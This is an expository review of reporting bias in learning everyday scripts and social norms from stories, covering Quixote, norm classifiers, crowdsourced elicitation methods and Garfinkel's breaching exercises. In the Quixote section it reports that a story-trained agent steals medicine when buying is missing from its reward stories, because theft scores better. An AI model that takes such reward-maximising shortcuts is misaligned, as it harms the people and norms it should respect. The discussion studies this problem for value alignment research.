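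A mention of paying the cashier therefore means something different in a list of typical steps, in a conversation between roommates and in the speech of somebody who describes everything. A learner that pools all three treats them as the same evidence. To tell them apart, it would need to know which steps are too obvious to mention, and that is part of the script it is trying to learn.

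## What happens to social norms that nobody states?

A script learner that takes paying for an optional part of shopping has made a small mistake if it only answers questions about stories. If it runs errands, it will steal. Reporting bias therefore looks most harmful where it hides social norms. The argument for this has three premises:

- A learner that takes part in an activity needs to know its norms as well as its steps.
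- The more widely people follow a norm, the less they mention it.
- A learner that has only text can learn only what the text contains.

If all of this is true, a learner is least likely to find the norms it needs most. How true this is depends on the kind of norm.

### Steps, manners and prohibitions

Some norms require a step, such as queuing, showing a prescription or paying. These norms are the most likely to appear in text, because following them is an event, and people mention it much as they mention other events. Paying was among the actions that Bower and colleagues' students listed most often for a restaurant visit. But a mention shows only that people pay, not that they have to. The students' lists include looking at the menu in the same form, although a customer who knows what she wants can skip that step.

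Other norms govern how people carry out a step. Customers keep some distance from the person at the counter and lower their voices when they name an illness. Such a norm appears in an account only if the writer mentions the step and also describes how they did it, so the probabilities of the two multiply. If half of the people who queue mention the queue, and one in a hundred of those also says where they stood, the distance will appear in one account out of 200.

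The way researchers collect stories can remove evidence of a norm. DARPA, the US defence research agency, describes a system called Scheherazade that learns from crowdsourced stories and tells contributors to put only one event and one verb in each sentence. Someone who follows this instruction can write "I waited in line" but not "I waited behind the line until the woman in front had finished." InScript has a similar gap, because its labels are for verbs and noun phrases. One bather wrote that he washed "carefully" because he did not want to spill water on the floor. Modi and colleagues use this sentence to illustrate their label for things that don't belong to the scenario, in this case the floor. The bather came close to stating a norm against flooding the bathroom, but the scheme has no label for it.

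Some norms prohibit things that hardly anyone considers doing, such as going behind a pharmacy counter or drinking the cough syrup before buying it. An act that nobody performs has no mention rate. A prohibition can get into text only if somebody breaks it or states it, and people mostly state rules that others might otherwise break. A pharmacy may put a "staff only" sign on a door that customers could mistake for the toilet, but it doesn't put up a sign about drinking the cough syrup.

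### A visit to the pharmacy

The table lists nine things a customer might do while picking up medicine. The entries are rough judgements about an ordinary pharmacy, not measurements.

| Act | Status | Do most customers do it? | Do people mention it when it happens? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for the medicine | required | yes | yes |
| Waiting one's turn | required | yes | only if the wait is long |
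| Standing back from the customer at the counter | required | yes | no |
| Asking about side effects | permitted | no | yes |
| Putting the medicine in a bag | permitted | yes | no |
| Reading the posters on the wall | permitted | no | no |
| Pushing in front of someone | forbidden | no | yes |
| Reading the label on a stranger's medicine | forbidden | no | no |
| Taking medicine from behind the counter | forbidden | no | yes |

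A typical account will mention paying and perhaps the wait. It will leave out standing back, which is required, and the bag and the posters, which are permitted. It will also leave out all three forbidden acts, because they didn't happen. An act that an account doesn't mention could therefore be required, permitted or forbidden.

Suppose 10,000 customers each write about a visit. Of these, 9,900 stand back, and one in a thousand of them mentions it. A thousand read the posters, and one in a hundred of them mentions it. Twenty see somebody push in, and half of them mention it. Each act then appears in about ten accounts. A learner with only a hundred of the accounts has a 90 percent chance of finding no mention of any given one of these acts. The lack of a mention therefore doesn't help the learner tell whether an act is required, optional or forbidden.

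Knowing how often people really do these things would help only a little. A camera in the pharmacy would show that customers stand back and rarely push in, and that nearly everyone puts the medicine in a bag. But the film would not show that only standing back is a duty.

The learner lacks negative examples, meaning acts that somebody has marked as wrong, so it needs a general policy for acts it has never read about. If it avoids all such acts, it can't put the medicine in a bag, but if it allows them all, it may go behind the counter.

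### How stories became rewards

In *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents* (2016), Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison of Georgia Tech proposed teaching machines through stories, on the hypothesis that a program that understands stories can learn the values a culture holds tacitly. Riedl's reason, quoted in WABE's *Ga. Tech Scientists, Don Quixote Teach Robots Human Values*, is that a culture's stories "implicitly encode the values of the writers". In *Computational Narrative Intelligence* (2016), Riedl calls this kind of teaching "machine enculturation".

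His standard example is also a trip to the pharmacy. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2019), a sick person asks a robot to fetch a prescription drug and doesn't say how. A robot rewarded only for returning with the drug has an incentive to steal it, because stealing takes the fewest actions.

The Georgia Tech system, called Quixote, used reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) tries out actions and learns which ones bring the most reward in total. Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Towards Learning From Stories*, explain how they got the rewards from stories:

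1. The system groups sentences with similar meanings into events and discards sentences that fit no group.
2. It works out which events have to come before others and which never occur in the same story, and draws a graph of these relations.
3. It generates every story that the graph allows and arranges them as a tree, in which each branch is a different way for the errand to continue.
4. The agent earns a reward each time it does something that matches the next event on a branch. The reward is 10 points multiplied by the share of stories that include the event.
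5. Anything else the agent does costs it one point.

Harrison and Riedl weight the rewards this way because they expect storytellers to include the events that matter most. This works for paying, which is both important and easy to mention, but badly for standing back at the counter. If one writer in 200 mentions keeping that distance, the step is worth a twentieth of a point, and only if the sentence gets through the first stage, where a lone sentence about an unusual topic is unlikely to fit any group.

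In *Learning from Stories*, Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl tested a story-trained agent in Pharmacy World, a simple simulated town with a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. After 200,000 practice runs, the agent got a prescription, withdrew money, bought the drugs and went home. If it couldn't get a prescription, it bought a weaker drug. In a user study, people watched pairs of replays and said which agent behaved more like a human. In 108 comparisons with an agent rewarded only for bringing the drugs home, people chose the story-trained agent 74 times and the other 20 times, and saw no difference 14 times.

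These results provide little evidence about reporting bias, however, because Harrison and Riedl generated the 213 stories from the pharmacy graph instead of collecting them from people. They drew the graph by hand and included all the important steps.

A further test by Harrison and colleagues comes much closer. To see what would happen if the system failed to match a story event to anything the agent could do, they deleted events from the tree one at a time. This has the same effect as if no storyteller had mentioned the event. In most cases the agent still behaved acceptably, but it stole when they deleted any one of three events: withdrawing money, buying the strong drugs or buying the weak drugs.

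When the stories leave out buying, the agent steals because stealing loses one point fewer. It can steal the drugs in one action, but to buy them it has to ask for them and then purchase them. Suppose that 80 percent of the stories include buying. Asking loses one point and purchasing gains eight, for a total of plus seven, compared with minus one for stealing. If none of the stories include buying, purchasing also loses a point, so buying totals minus two while stealing stays at minus one.

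A heavier penalty for acts outside the stories would not fix this. At 100 points per act, the agent would lose 200 points for buying the drugs and 100 for stealing them, which makes theft more attractive than before. With no penalty, the agent would have no reason to prefer either. Because the stories don't mention theft, asking the pharmacist for the drugs or walking down the street, all three get the same penalty, and no single value can separate the forbidden acts from the harmless ones.

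In a comment quoted in a LessWrong post about the paper, Riedl explains that Quixote "simply prefers to not steal" after imitating the stories, rather than having learned the lesson "do not steal."

The deletion test is also evidence about whether a learner needs an activity's norms. The agent needed the stories to include buying only because stealing was possible and quicker. This happened with three events in a simulated town with few possible actions. A real pharmacy has many more shortcuts, and people don't notice most of them because they would never use them. For instance, pushing to the front of a queue saves time, but Pharmacy World had no queue.

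Quixote's rewards also depend on what the stories are about. In another paper, *Learning From Stories*, Harrison and Riedl (2016) used Mechanical Turk workers' stories about a bank robbery involving a robber, a teller and the police. When rewarded only for leaving the bank with the money, the robber walked in, opened the cash register and left without dealing with anybody. The stories were meant to make the robbery go as people expect, which they can do because the method rewards whatever storytellers describe, whether or not they approve of it. This makes little difference with stories about errands, since the people in them mostly behave well.

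Using real stories also caused losses, because the system kept only events whose wording was close enough to the name of an available action. Raising the required similarity from 0.6 to 0.7 and then 0.8 reduced the number of distinct plots from 2,936 to 52 and then 3. A filter like this may remove even the norms that writers do mention.

### Stories with labels

A natural remedy is to use stories that show bad behaviour and mark it as bad. Spencer Frazier and colleagues did this in *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019). They considered crowdsourced stories too expensive, so they looked for existing text that taught norms and chose *Goofus and Gallant*, a comic strip in an American children's magazine in which Gallant behaves well and Goofus behaves badly. They trained programs to classify descriptions of behaviour as normative or not, depending on which boy it resembled, and then tested the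 programs on other kinds of story.

A follow-up, *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (2021), used such a classifier in text-based games. The agent got one reward for completing its task and another for acting normatively, so the task's designer did not have to think about norms. The agents completed their tasks, and people judged their behaviour to be more normative. This improves on Quixote, since the agent can lose points because an act is bad, not only because no story mentions it.

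The labels don't cover everything in the pharmacy table, though. People write cautionary comics about things that children actually do, such as grabbing and interrupting, and a strip in which Goofus drinks the cough syrup in the shop would confuse more readers than it taught. The classifier also has only two categories, so it has to label reading the posters as either normative or not, even though nobody minds whether a customer reads them.

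*Story Shaping*, by Peng, Cui and colleagues, deals more directly with norms about how to do things. Its motivation is that designers often care how an agent achieves a result, not just whether it does. The agent builds a picture of the world from an example story and rewards itself when its own surroundings come to resemble that picture. The method can teach any way of doing things that the storyteller describes, but if the storyteller never mentions where the customer stood, the agent gets no reward for standing in the same place.

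### Complaints, excuses and sanctions

The best reply to the argument is that people talk about norms when somebody breaks them. Bruner thought every story worth telling contains a breach, and Labov listed moral indignation among the few subjects that are almost always reportable. A customer who would have no reason to mention waiting his turn may write a paragraph about a stranger who took his place in line.

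A complaint also includes a judgment, so it removes the ambiguity that silence leaves about whether an act is forbidden. Someone who writes "she had the nerve to walk straight past the line" makes clear that the act is forbidden, which a count of events could not show. An excuse such as "Sorry, I just have a quick question" shows that customers should normally wait, and that quick questions might be an exception. If the pharmacist sends the woman to the back of the line, a reader learns how seriously people take the rule and who enforces it. The earlier story in which John forgets his wallet and has to wash dishes shows the same about the rule that customers must pay.

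How often a norm gets into text this way depends on how often people break it and how often they mention the breach. Suppose there are a million accounts of pharmacy visits. If somebody pushes in on one visit in 500, as in the invented numbers above, and half of the writers mention it, there will be 1,000 complaints about pushing in. If a customer takes medicine from behind the counter on one visit in a million, and everyone who sees it writes about it, there will be one complaint about that. There will be no complaints about drinking the cough syrup in the shop if nobody has ever done it.

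So the better people keep a norm, the less is written about it, as argued. But more text helps with norms in a way that it doesn't help with frequencies. A hundred times as many accounts would include about a hundred thefts from behind the counter, and even one horrified account can be enough to show that customers mustn't take things from there.

Breaches also have to be serious enough to annoy someone before they get mentioned. A person who stands a little too close to the counter breaks a norm, but the customer being served will probably just turn her shoulder and forget about it. Distance between customers became a common topic in 2020, when shops marked their floors during the pandemic, because the rule had changed and people had to tell each other what it was.

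### Scripts from bad dinners

Rudinger, Demberg and colleagues (2015) had programs learn the restaurant script from a collection made up largely of breaches. The stories in *Learning to Predict Script Events from Domain-Specific Text* come from Dinners from Hell, a website where people post accounts of terrible restaurant meals. This is a sensible choice if people rarely write about dinners that go well.

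Accounts of bad dinners include much of the ordinary routine, because the writer needs it to explain what went wrong. An invented complaint might read: "We waited forty minutes for menus, the waiter brought the wrong soup, and when we pointed it out he rolled his eyes. We paid and left no tip." A careful reader who had never been to a restaurant could infer that menus should come soon after guests sit down, that waiters should bring what people ordered and be polite about mistakes, and that guests pay even for a bad meal but may withhold the tip. The reader would learn less about norms from a list of steps in which guests read the menu, order, eat and pay.

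A program that learns which events tend to occur together would instead infer from these stories that the wrong soup often follows the order and that complaining is a normal step between eating and paying. It would probably learn least about the norms for guests who write reviews, because they complain about waiters, cooks and fellow diners more readily than about themselves.

Rudinger and colleagues' test could not detect these distortions. They removed an event from a story and checked how well each program could predict it from the remaining events. If writers usually complain after getting the wrong dish, a program does well by predicting a complaint. A program can therefore do well by learning what these writers mention, including their bias towards disasters. The test also cannot show whether a program has learned an unstated step, because the researchers can only remove events that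 somebody wrote down.

Accounts of bad dinners would also be unsuitable for Quixote, which treats the stories it learns from as examples of acceptable behaviour. If it were trained on this website, it might reward a waiter for bringing the wrong soup. A learner can use accounts of breaches only if it can tell that the writer is complaining, and it then has to infer from "he rolled his eyes" that waiters shouldn't roll their eyes. People who already know the norms do this without effort, but a learner that doesn't know them has to rely on other signs, such as angry wording or a refused tip.

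### Norms that follow from other norms

The premise that a learner can learn only what the text contains is the weakest of the three. People know the general rule that stealing is wrong, which is well covered in laws, sermons and crime reports, and do not have separate rules for cough syrup, plasters and reading glasses. Anyone who knows this rule, and knows that the goods on the shelves belong to the shop, can work out that it is wrong to steal an item no story has ever mentioned. Kim and colleagues' blind participants seem to have worked out in a similar way that birds they had never seen have feathers.

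This makes the endless list of things nobody would do in a pharmacy much less of a problem, since a few general rules about property, safety and respect cover most of it. Quixote stole because it had only points for particular events and no such rules. That is a serious fault in Quixote, but it doesn't show that text lacks the rule against stealing.

General rules are less useful for conventions. In some places customers take a numbered ticket, in others they form a line, and in others they ask who came last and remember that person's face. A newcomer cannot use principles of fairness to work out which to expect. Standing back from the counter is only partly a convention. Someone who knows that people like to discuss their illnesses in private can infer that customers should keep some distance, but not whether it should be one metre or three.

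A convention that differs between countries has a fair chance of being written down, because visitors get it wrong or find it strange. Travel guides and letters home, for example, contain plenty of remarks about how people queue in other countries. A convention that is the same everywhere a writer has been is unlikely to be mentioned unless breaking it causes trouble.

The argument holds best for norms about how people carry out a step, when breaking them is too minor to complain about and no general rule settles the details. How close to stand and how long to look at a stranger are likely examples. It holds reasonably well for obligations that look just like habits, because a thousand accounts of customers who showed their prescriptions don't establish that they were required to. It fails for norms about paying, queuing and stealing, because people mention them, complain when someone breaks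 them or state a general rule that covers them.

A lack of complaints can also be evidence that an act is allowed. If a learner has evidence that customers often read the posters, and has seen a thousand complaints about pushing in and none about posters, it can reasonably conclude that reading them is allowed. This works only for acts that people are known to perform and would complain about if they were wrong. It doesn't work for standing a little too close, because people who mind that rarely say so. To find the limit, a researcher would have to ask them or stand too close.

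## Can better questions recover the missing steps?

People leave out routine steps because their listeners know them, because the steps are dull, or because they no longer notice doing them. Researchers can recover some of these steps by asking people to address a listener who knows less, by asking for something other than a story, or by asking about one gap at a time. It is less clear how much each method adds, because researchers usually changed several things at once and seldom counted the steps a plainer request would have produced.

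### Explaining to a child

If people leave out steps because they assume the listener knows them, the obvious remedy is to have them address someone who doesn't. Before collecting InScript, Modi and colleagues piloted differently worded instructions. They chose to ask for a story "as if explaining it to a child" and report that this produced fairly simple and explicit stories. They give no figures for the other wordings, so we can't tell how much the mention of a child contributed.

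The stories do include steps that few bloggers would write. One person who wants a bath starts on the couch, stands up, walks to the bathroom and turns on the faucet. But the 150-word minimum may have drawn out these steps as much as the instruction to write as if for a child. A writer who has finished the bath after 90 words has to add something, and routine steps are easy to add. Writers also added other material, since 42 percent of the verbs in an average story describe something outside the scenario.

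"A child" is also a vague description of the listener. Most children have worn a seat belt, which may be one reason none of the flight stories mentions unfastening it.

Writers also differed in how much detail they thought a child needed. Flight stories had a standard deviation of 99 words, so stories of 150 and 350 words were both common. Bath stories varied much less in length. Stories about baking a cake were the second longest on average, and many resembled recipes, where readers don't mind seeing every step.

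### Writing a program for a robot

*VirtualHome* (Puig, Ra and colleagues, 2018) collected household activities in two forms. Crowd workers thought of an activity that starts in a given room and described it much as they would to a friend. Workers then turned these descriptions into programs that would make a robot carry out the activity. A program is a list of steps, each consisting of an action and the objects it involves. Workers assembled the steps from 77 ready-made blocks in an interface adapted from a children's programming language. They were instructed to include every step, even those the description left to common sense.

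The 1,814 descriptions averaged 22 words, and the 2,821 programs averaged 11.6 steps. That is fewer than two words per step, so the descriptions must have left out many steps. In an example from Puig and colleagues, someone tells a friend to switch on the television and watch it from the sofa, without mentioning the remote control or the need to sit down.

This method works against all three causes of omission. Writers can't rely on a robot to share their knowledge, and they have no reason to make a program entertaining. Building the list block by block may also help people notice steps that they perform automatically. If the list goes straight from walking to the sofa to watching television, for example, they can see that sitting down is missing.

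Many programs still had gaps. Five workers rated each of 100 programs. They judged 64 percent to be complete, 28 percent to be missing minor steps, such as walking to a chair before sitting on it, and 8 percent to be missing crucial ones, such as filling a glass before drinking from it. The raters could only report gaps they noticed, so the true share of incomplete programs is probably higher. Puig and colleagues' sample program for watching television ends with the person on the sofa and the television still on.

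The blocks brought back some reporting bias. Puig and colleagues chose them by counting the verbs in the descriptions, so an action that people rarely mention was less likely to get a block. Workers could type in a missing action, but the researchers later excluded programs that relied on typed-in actions, which removed 446 of the first 1,703 programs, or 26 percent.

Programs also do little to recover background conditions. Puig and colleagues later built a simulated home in which a virtual character acts out the programs. The simulator adds any object that a program mentions but the home lacks, so a program for drinking juice can run without establishing that the home has any.

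### One gap at a time

People telling a whole story choose what to mention, but a question can direct them to a particular gap. Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018) used such questions in *ATOMIC* because they considered reporting bias in text too severe. Workers read a short description of an event, such as one person making another's coffee, and the question "Does PersonX typically need to do anything before this event?" Those who said yes could give up to four answers, and up to three workers answered for each event. One answer for the coffee event was putting the coffee in the filter. Together with eight other kinds of question, this produced 877,108 answers about 24,313 events.

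Besides making obvious answers welcome, the question directs people's attention to a particular moment, which may help them report steps they perform without thinking. But people may also invent steps to answer it. When other workers checked a random sample, they accepted 82 percent of the answers about what comes before an event, compared with 86 percent for all nine kinds of question. Nearly a fifth of the supposed earlier steps were therefore doubtful, even though the people answering could say that nothing was needed.

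Answers about isolated events are also hard to assemble into a script. Somebody who drinks coffee may have brewed it or bought it, and Sap and colleagues deliberately collected both answers. Mostafazadeh, Kalyanpur and colleagues (2020), in *GLUCOSE*, point out that ATOMIC lists going on vacation and attending a reunion as reasons for arriving the next day, and relaxing and meeting friends as results, but does not record which result goes with which reason.

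Mostafazadeh and colleagues therefore attached their questions to short stories. In one, Gage is riding his bike when a car turns in front of him, and he turns sharply, falls off and skins his knee. For each sentence, workers answered ten questions about what led to it and what followed. Three of the questions are about background conditions, which the other methods barely cover. These conditions are where people were, what they possessed and what else had to be true. For Gage's sharp turn, the answers included that he had a bike and was close to the car. The questions about results also elicit consequences that are sure to follow, for instance that a person who receives something then has it.

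Workers had to score at least 90 percent on a test, experts reviewed their work, and three workers answered for every sentence. They produced about 670,000 statements and general rules from 4,881 stories. On average, they filled in 4.5 of the ten answers and marked the others as not applicable.

Many of the answers only connected things the story already said. Mostafazadeh and colleagues examined 100 samples for each of two questions, one about an event that caused what the sentence described and the other about an event that resulted from it. At least one of the three workers had added something new in 66 percent of the samples for the first question and 63 percent for the second. If the workers' chances of adding something new were independent, each had only about a 30 percent chance.

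The workers also missed conditions that the questions covered. No answer appears for what else had to be true when Gage turned sharply, although the bike had to be moving. More specific questions might have helped, but Mostafazadeh and colleagues started with 18 questions and cut them to ten that workers could reliably tell apart.

This method is also expensive. Each set of ten questions took almost nine minutes and cost $1.60. Covering one InScript story of average length with three workers would take more than five hours of work in total and cost about $60, while the story itself cost 50 cents to write.

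### Five to seven events

Sakaguchi, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021), in *proScript*, asked for much less. Crowd workers listed five to seven essential events for a scenario, estimated how long each takes, and put them in order. The scenarios ranged from turning on a light to opening a small business. The 6,414 scripts averaged 5.45 events, close to the minimum of five.

The limit suited Sakaguchi and colleagues, who wanted only the essential steps, but it forces workers to omit the rest. A worker who can list only seven steps for a flight must leave out at least three quarters of the 29 event types in InScript's template. A missing step then shows only that the worker thought other events were more important.

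Having other people check the scripts did little to recover missing steps. Sakaguchi and colleagues had two more workers sort each set of events and kept a script only if the orders agreed well enough, but these workers could not add anything. In a separate test, people could revise the scripts freely. None of the sampled changes to scripts written by people supplied a missing event. Of these changes, 27 percent only altered the level of detail, and another 23 percent made the script wrong or worse.

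### Where to stop

In one example of a change in the level of detail, the reviser adds opening the bedroom door between getting out of bed and going to the kitchen. The reviser could equally have added reaching for the handle, or lifting an arm to reach it. A request for every step has no clear stopping point, because people can always divide a step further. ATOMIC's question has no last answer either, since one has to open the bag before putting coffee in the filter, and find the bag before opening it.

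Sakaguchi and colleagues used this by taking neighbouring events from finished scripts as new, finer-grained scenarios. If workers expanded every event into a script of average length, they would have about 30 events after one round, 162 after two and 882 after three.

A list can therefore be complete only for a particular purpose. In VirtualHome, the blocks limited the level of detail, so nobody had to describe how fingers close around a glass. The household robot in *CIRRA* (2026) similarly compares each instruction with a list of its own skills and of places in the home. If an action doesn't match exactly one skill, or a necessary location is missing, the robot asks the user. This determines when it stops asking, but the check covers only actions and places, so an instruction to put a pan in the cupboard would pass even if the pan were still hot.

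Stopping too late also causes trouble. *Distill* (2026) describes over-specification as a natural and well-documented tendency when people write step-by-step instructions. Somebody might write that the robot should take the blue cup from the left-hand shelf, when any cup would do. A script learner would then have to separate the steps of the activity from one person's habits.

### Letting other people fill the gaps

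People skip steps when they describe a routine, but readers can supply them, so researchers have had some people write descriptions and others fill in the gaps. *MCScript2.0* (2019) is a collection of stories with questions that readers have to answer from common sense. In an earlier version, the question writers saw only a summary of the scenario, and their questions were too general. When question writers see the whole text, it usually contains the answers to their questions. For the new version, workers wrote questions about routine details in selected sentences, and the researchers hid those sentences from the people who answered.

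This is a good way to test whether people share a piece of knowledge, but it only works for steps that some writer mentioned. Annotators who add unstated events to a text could, in principle, include a step that every writer skipped, such as unfastening the seat belt, if they think of it. *Causal Inference of Script Knowledge* (2020) uses 2,000 examples with such additions to adjust a program that had learned from a much larger collection without them.

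### Language models as interviewers

A good interviewer, unlike a fixed list of questions, can ask about whatever the last answer left out. For example, surgeons who taught an emergency procedure described more steps when prompted. Interviewing thousands of people this way costs too much, so researchers have tried having language models ask the follow-up questions. Most of this work is about surveys, jobs and household objects rather than scripts.

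In the largest experiment, Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025, *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*) randomly assigned 1,800 people to one of three versions of a survey on politics, the economy, news and work. One version had no follow-up questions. In the other two, a chatbot built on GPT-3 asked people either to confirm its interpretation of their answer or to elaborate or clarify. It asked at most one follow-up per question, because too many can make people stop answering. The chatbot's questions made the open-ended answers more detailed and informative, but respondents liked the survey slightly less.

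Respondents also tended to agree with the chatbot when its interpretation was wrong. The easiest way to ask about an unstated step is to name it, but some people who never checked the water temperature would probably say yes to "Did you check the temperature?" An open question, such as "What did you do between turning on the water and getting in?", avoids this problem but gives less help to someone who checks without noticing.

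The effort of answering may be a bigger obstacle than the quality of the questions. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), respondents found an interview with a language model more engaging than a standard survey, and most thought it captured their views much better. Many still preferred the standard survey for the next round, except those who had chosen to speak instead of type.

*Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (2025) compares GPT-4o with people who interview clients about what new software should do. With little guidance, the model's questions were about as good as the human ones. When the model had to address common mistakes by interviewers, raters preferred its questions for relevance, clarity and informativeness. Giving a model a list of the kinds of steps people tend to skip might similarly improve its questions about routines, although nobody seems to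 have tested this.

Language models ask precise questions when an instruction is clearly missing a detail. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) gave three models instructions for stacking blocks, some of which left out a colour or a number. All but four of the 168 clarification questions concerned the missing detail. A stack of blocks has to have a colour, so the omission was detectable, but nothing in "I got off the plane" shows that a step is missing.

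A robot can find such gaps by considering what it will have to do. In *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), smart glasses let a robot see what the wearer sees. The system lists the tasks it could do with an object, works out what it would need to know, and asks only about what it hasn't learned. If it sees somebody pour coffee into a mug, it may ask whose mug it is and what they use it for. These questions concern personal habits, but the same method would suit shared scripts, and it offers another answer to the stopping problem.

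Eighteen people tidied objects in a simulated home and taught a robot in three ways. They chose what to teach it, answered its questions after the task, or answered them during the task. Keeping track of what the robot still needed to be taught was less of a burden when the robot asked questions. Overall workload did not differ significantly, and 11 of the 18 preferred being asked during the task, though some found this disruptive.

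*Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (2025) proposes an agent that questions employees and bases each new question on their earlier answers. In the formal description, the agent's reward depends on how closely its understanding matches the expected complete knowledge. This reward would show when to stop asking questions, but only someone who already has the complete knowledge could calculate it.

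When people can't report what they do, researchers can use a model to analyse their behaviour instead. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) uses GPT-4o to derive guidance for tutors from recorded conversations that include both novice and expert replies. It compares this guidance with a three-step framework that earlier researchers developed by interviewing expert tutors. The method avoids relying on experts to describe skills they use automatically, though the title is a strong claim for the result. But tutoring happens largely in words, so it leaves a transcript, unlike taking a bath.

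### Which comparisons were controlled

To show that a better question recovers missing steps, a study has to compare it with a plainer one while keeping everything else the same.

| Comparison | Controlled? | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Stories for a child and other wordings (Modi and colleagues) | unclear | no published figures |
| Programs and descriptions (Puig and colleagues) | no | the audience, the format and the demand for every step all changed |
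| The surgeons' free and prompted accounts | no | prompting came second, so they had already been through the procedure once |
| Surveys with and without a chatbot's follow-ups (Barari and colleagues) | yes, by random assignment | opinions and facts about oneself, not routines |
| Teaching a robot with and without its questions (Hu and colleagues) | yes, the same people tried each arrangement | 18 people; the findings concern the burden of teaching |
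| Follow-up questions by GPT-4o and by people (*Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation*) | yes | ratings of the questions, not of the answers they would get |

ATOMIC, GLUCOSE and proScript don't appear in the table because they did not compare their questions with a plainer request for the same routines. The controlled studies give good reason to think that follow-up questions bring out more detail, but none of them counted the steps of an everyday activity. The best evidence on routines is still the contrast between 22-word descriptions and programs of nearly 12 steps. The difference is too large to dismiss, but we can't tell whether the robot, the blocks or the demand for every step caused it. A simple first test would be to ask one group of people to list every step for a friend and another group to list them for a robot.

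## Can people be brought to state the norms they take for granted?

It is harder to get people to state norms than steps, because someone who follows a norm often has no action to report. A worker who writes a program for a household robot may remember that the robot has to sit down before it watches television, but is unlikely to add that it mustn't sit on somebody already on the sofa. Researchers have therefore tried breaking norms on purpose, asking what is allowed in a particular place, asking for the rule behind a particular incident, and studying what people punish. All of these methods have the most difficulty with prohibitions that nobody breaks, such as the one against drinking a pharmacy's cough syrup before paying for it.

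### What people said and what they understood

Harold Garfinkel described several exercises for his students in his 1964 article "Studies of the Routine Grounds of Everyday Activities", reprinted in *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (Garfinkel, 1967). In one, students wrote down an ordinary conversation on the left side of a sheet and, on the right, what the speakers had understood they were talking about.

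One student recorded himself telling his wife that Dana had put a penny in a parking meter without being picked up. In the right-hand column, he explained that Dana, their four-year-old son, had always needed lifting to reach the meter before, and that he was bringing Dana home from nursery school at the time. His wife asked whether he had taken Dana to the record store. She had worked out from the meter that they had stopped somewhere, and she knew her husband had been to the store, but not whether he went before or after picking Dana up.

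The right-hand column includes a great deal that was left unsaid, but most of it is about this couple, down to a broken lace on one of the husband's brown shoes, and hardly any of it is a rule of conduct. The conversation starts from somebody paying a parking meter, yet the rule that drivers have to pay is in neither column. The exercise brings out what the speakers had in mind, which probably did not include the norm.

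Garfinkel went further, arguing that common understandings cannot consist of a measured amount of agreement on certain topics. Listeners often have to wait for later remarks to find out what an earlier one meant, and the same words mean different things depending on who is speaking and what has happened before. He rejected the idea that shared knowledge is a set of entries people look up. If he is right, people judge each case as it comes up, and there is no complete list of norms for researchers to recover.

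### Breaking a norm to make it visible

In another exercise, Garfinkel's students asked friends and relatives to clarify ordinary remarks, without showing that the request was unusual. Twenty-three students reported 25 such encounters. A woman in a car pool mentioned that she'd had a flat tire, and when the student asked what she meant, she looked stunned and then answered angrily that a flat tire is a flat tire. Another student asked her husband what kind of tiredness he felt and then which old movies he meant, and he eventually told her to drop dead.

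Quality Research International's *Researching the Real World* describes another exercise, in which students behaved like boarders in their own homes for 15 to 60 minutes. They were to be polite, use formal terms of address, avoid personal subjects and speak only when spoken to. This would be good manners in a real boarder, but in a family member it breaks a norm against formality that few people would think to list among the rules of their home.

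These breaches show that people hold an expectation and will defend it, but rarely lead anyone to put it into words. Garfinkel prints seven accounts of the clarification exercise. In four of them, the other person asked what was wrong with the student. Only two people came close to stating a rule. One told the student that "everyone understands my statements and you should be no exception", and the other asked, "We never talk this way, do we?" Garfinkel had to work out the norm himself, roughly that people should let each other's everyday remarks pass without demanding definitions. He called such expectations "seen but unnoticed".

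One of Garfinkel's breaches did lead people to state a norm. Lynch (2023), in *Garfinkel's Praxeological "Experiments"*, describes a game of tic-tac-toe in which one player draws a mark across the line between two squares. Opponents regularly objected that this was against the rules, although nobody had stated such a rule before the game. The objection may have come easily because players are used to citing the rules of games. But someone asked beforehand to explain tic-tac-toe would probably not have said that a mark must stay inside one square.

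According to Lynch, Garfinkel called the exercises demonstrations, or "aids to a sluggish imagination", and wrote that they were not properly speaking experimental. This seems the right description. The students provoked people they knew and wrote the reports themselves, and Garfinkel printed excerpts he considered typical without counting how many of the 25 encounters ended in anger. He also had no comparison group, and some of the annoyance may have come from being questioned repeatedly, which is tiresome even when the questions are sensible. One student's fiancée answered his questions as if they were reasonable for a minute and a half before she objected, whereas the woman with the flat tire objected at once. The exercises show that the expectation exists, but not how widely or strongly people hold it.

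Breaching works especially well for norms about manner, such as how close to stand or how formally to speak. These breaches do little harm, and people react to them on the spot even if they would never write about them afterwards. The method works much less well for serious prohibitions that nobody breaks. The researcher has to think of the act first, and a teacher could not reasonably ask students to, for example, drink medicine they haven't paid for.

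### Listing the norms of a place

A more direct method is to show people a place and ask what they should and shouldn't do there. Malle, Austerweil and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations*, used pictures of eight public scenes: a library, a restaurant, a beach, a boardroom, a cave, a jogging path, a public restroom and a vegetable harvest. They analysed answers from 119 people, who each saw four of the pictures. One group had a minute per picture to list what one is supposed to do there, another listed what one is allowed to do, and a third listed what one is not allowed to do.

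Malle and colleagues then showed the same pictures to about 350 other people, with 14 actions for each picture, presented one at a time. Seven were among the actions the first group had named most often for that scene, and seven came from other scenes. People answered yes or no to a question such as "Are you supposed to do this here?"

| | Supposed to | Allowed to | Not allowed to |
|---|---|---|---|
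| Norms listed per picture | 6.4 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| Average share of people who named each of the ten most common norms | 37% | 38% | 27% |
| Common norms listed for only one of the eight scenes | 87.5% | 82.5% | 48.8% |
| Second group: scene's own norms accepted | 95% | 98% | 83% |
| Second group: norms from other scenes accepted | 51% | 65% | 68% |
| Second group: average time to accept a scene's own norm | 1.09 s | 1.10 s | 1.52 s |

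People listed fewer prohibitions than duties, agreed on them less and took longer to recognise them. More time would probably not have helped, since people gave two thirds of their answers in the first half minute and most stopped before the minute was up. The word "not" in the question could have slowed people down, so Malle and colleagues repeated the listing task with 120 people per group, using the word "forbidden" instead, and people again did worse on prohibitions than on duties.

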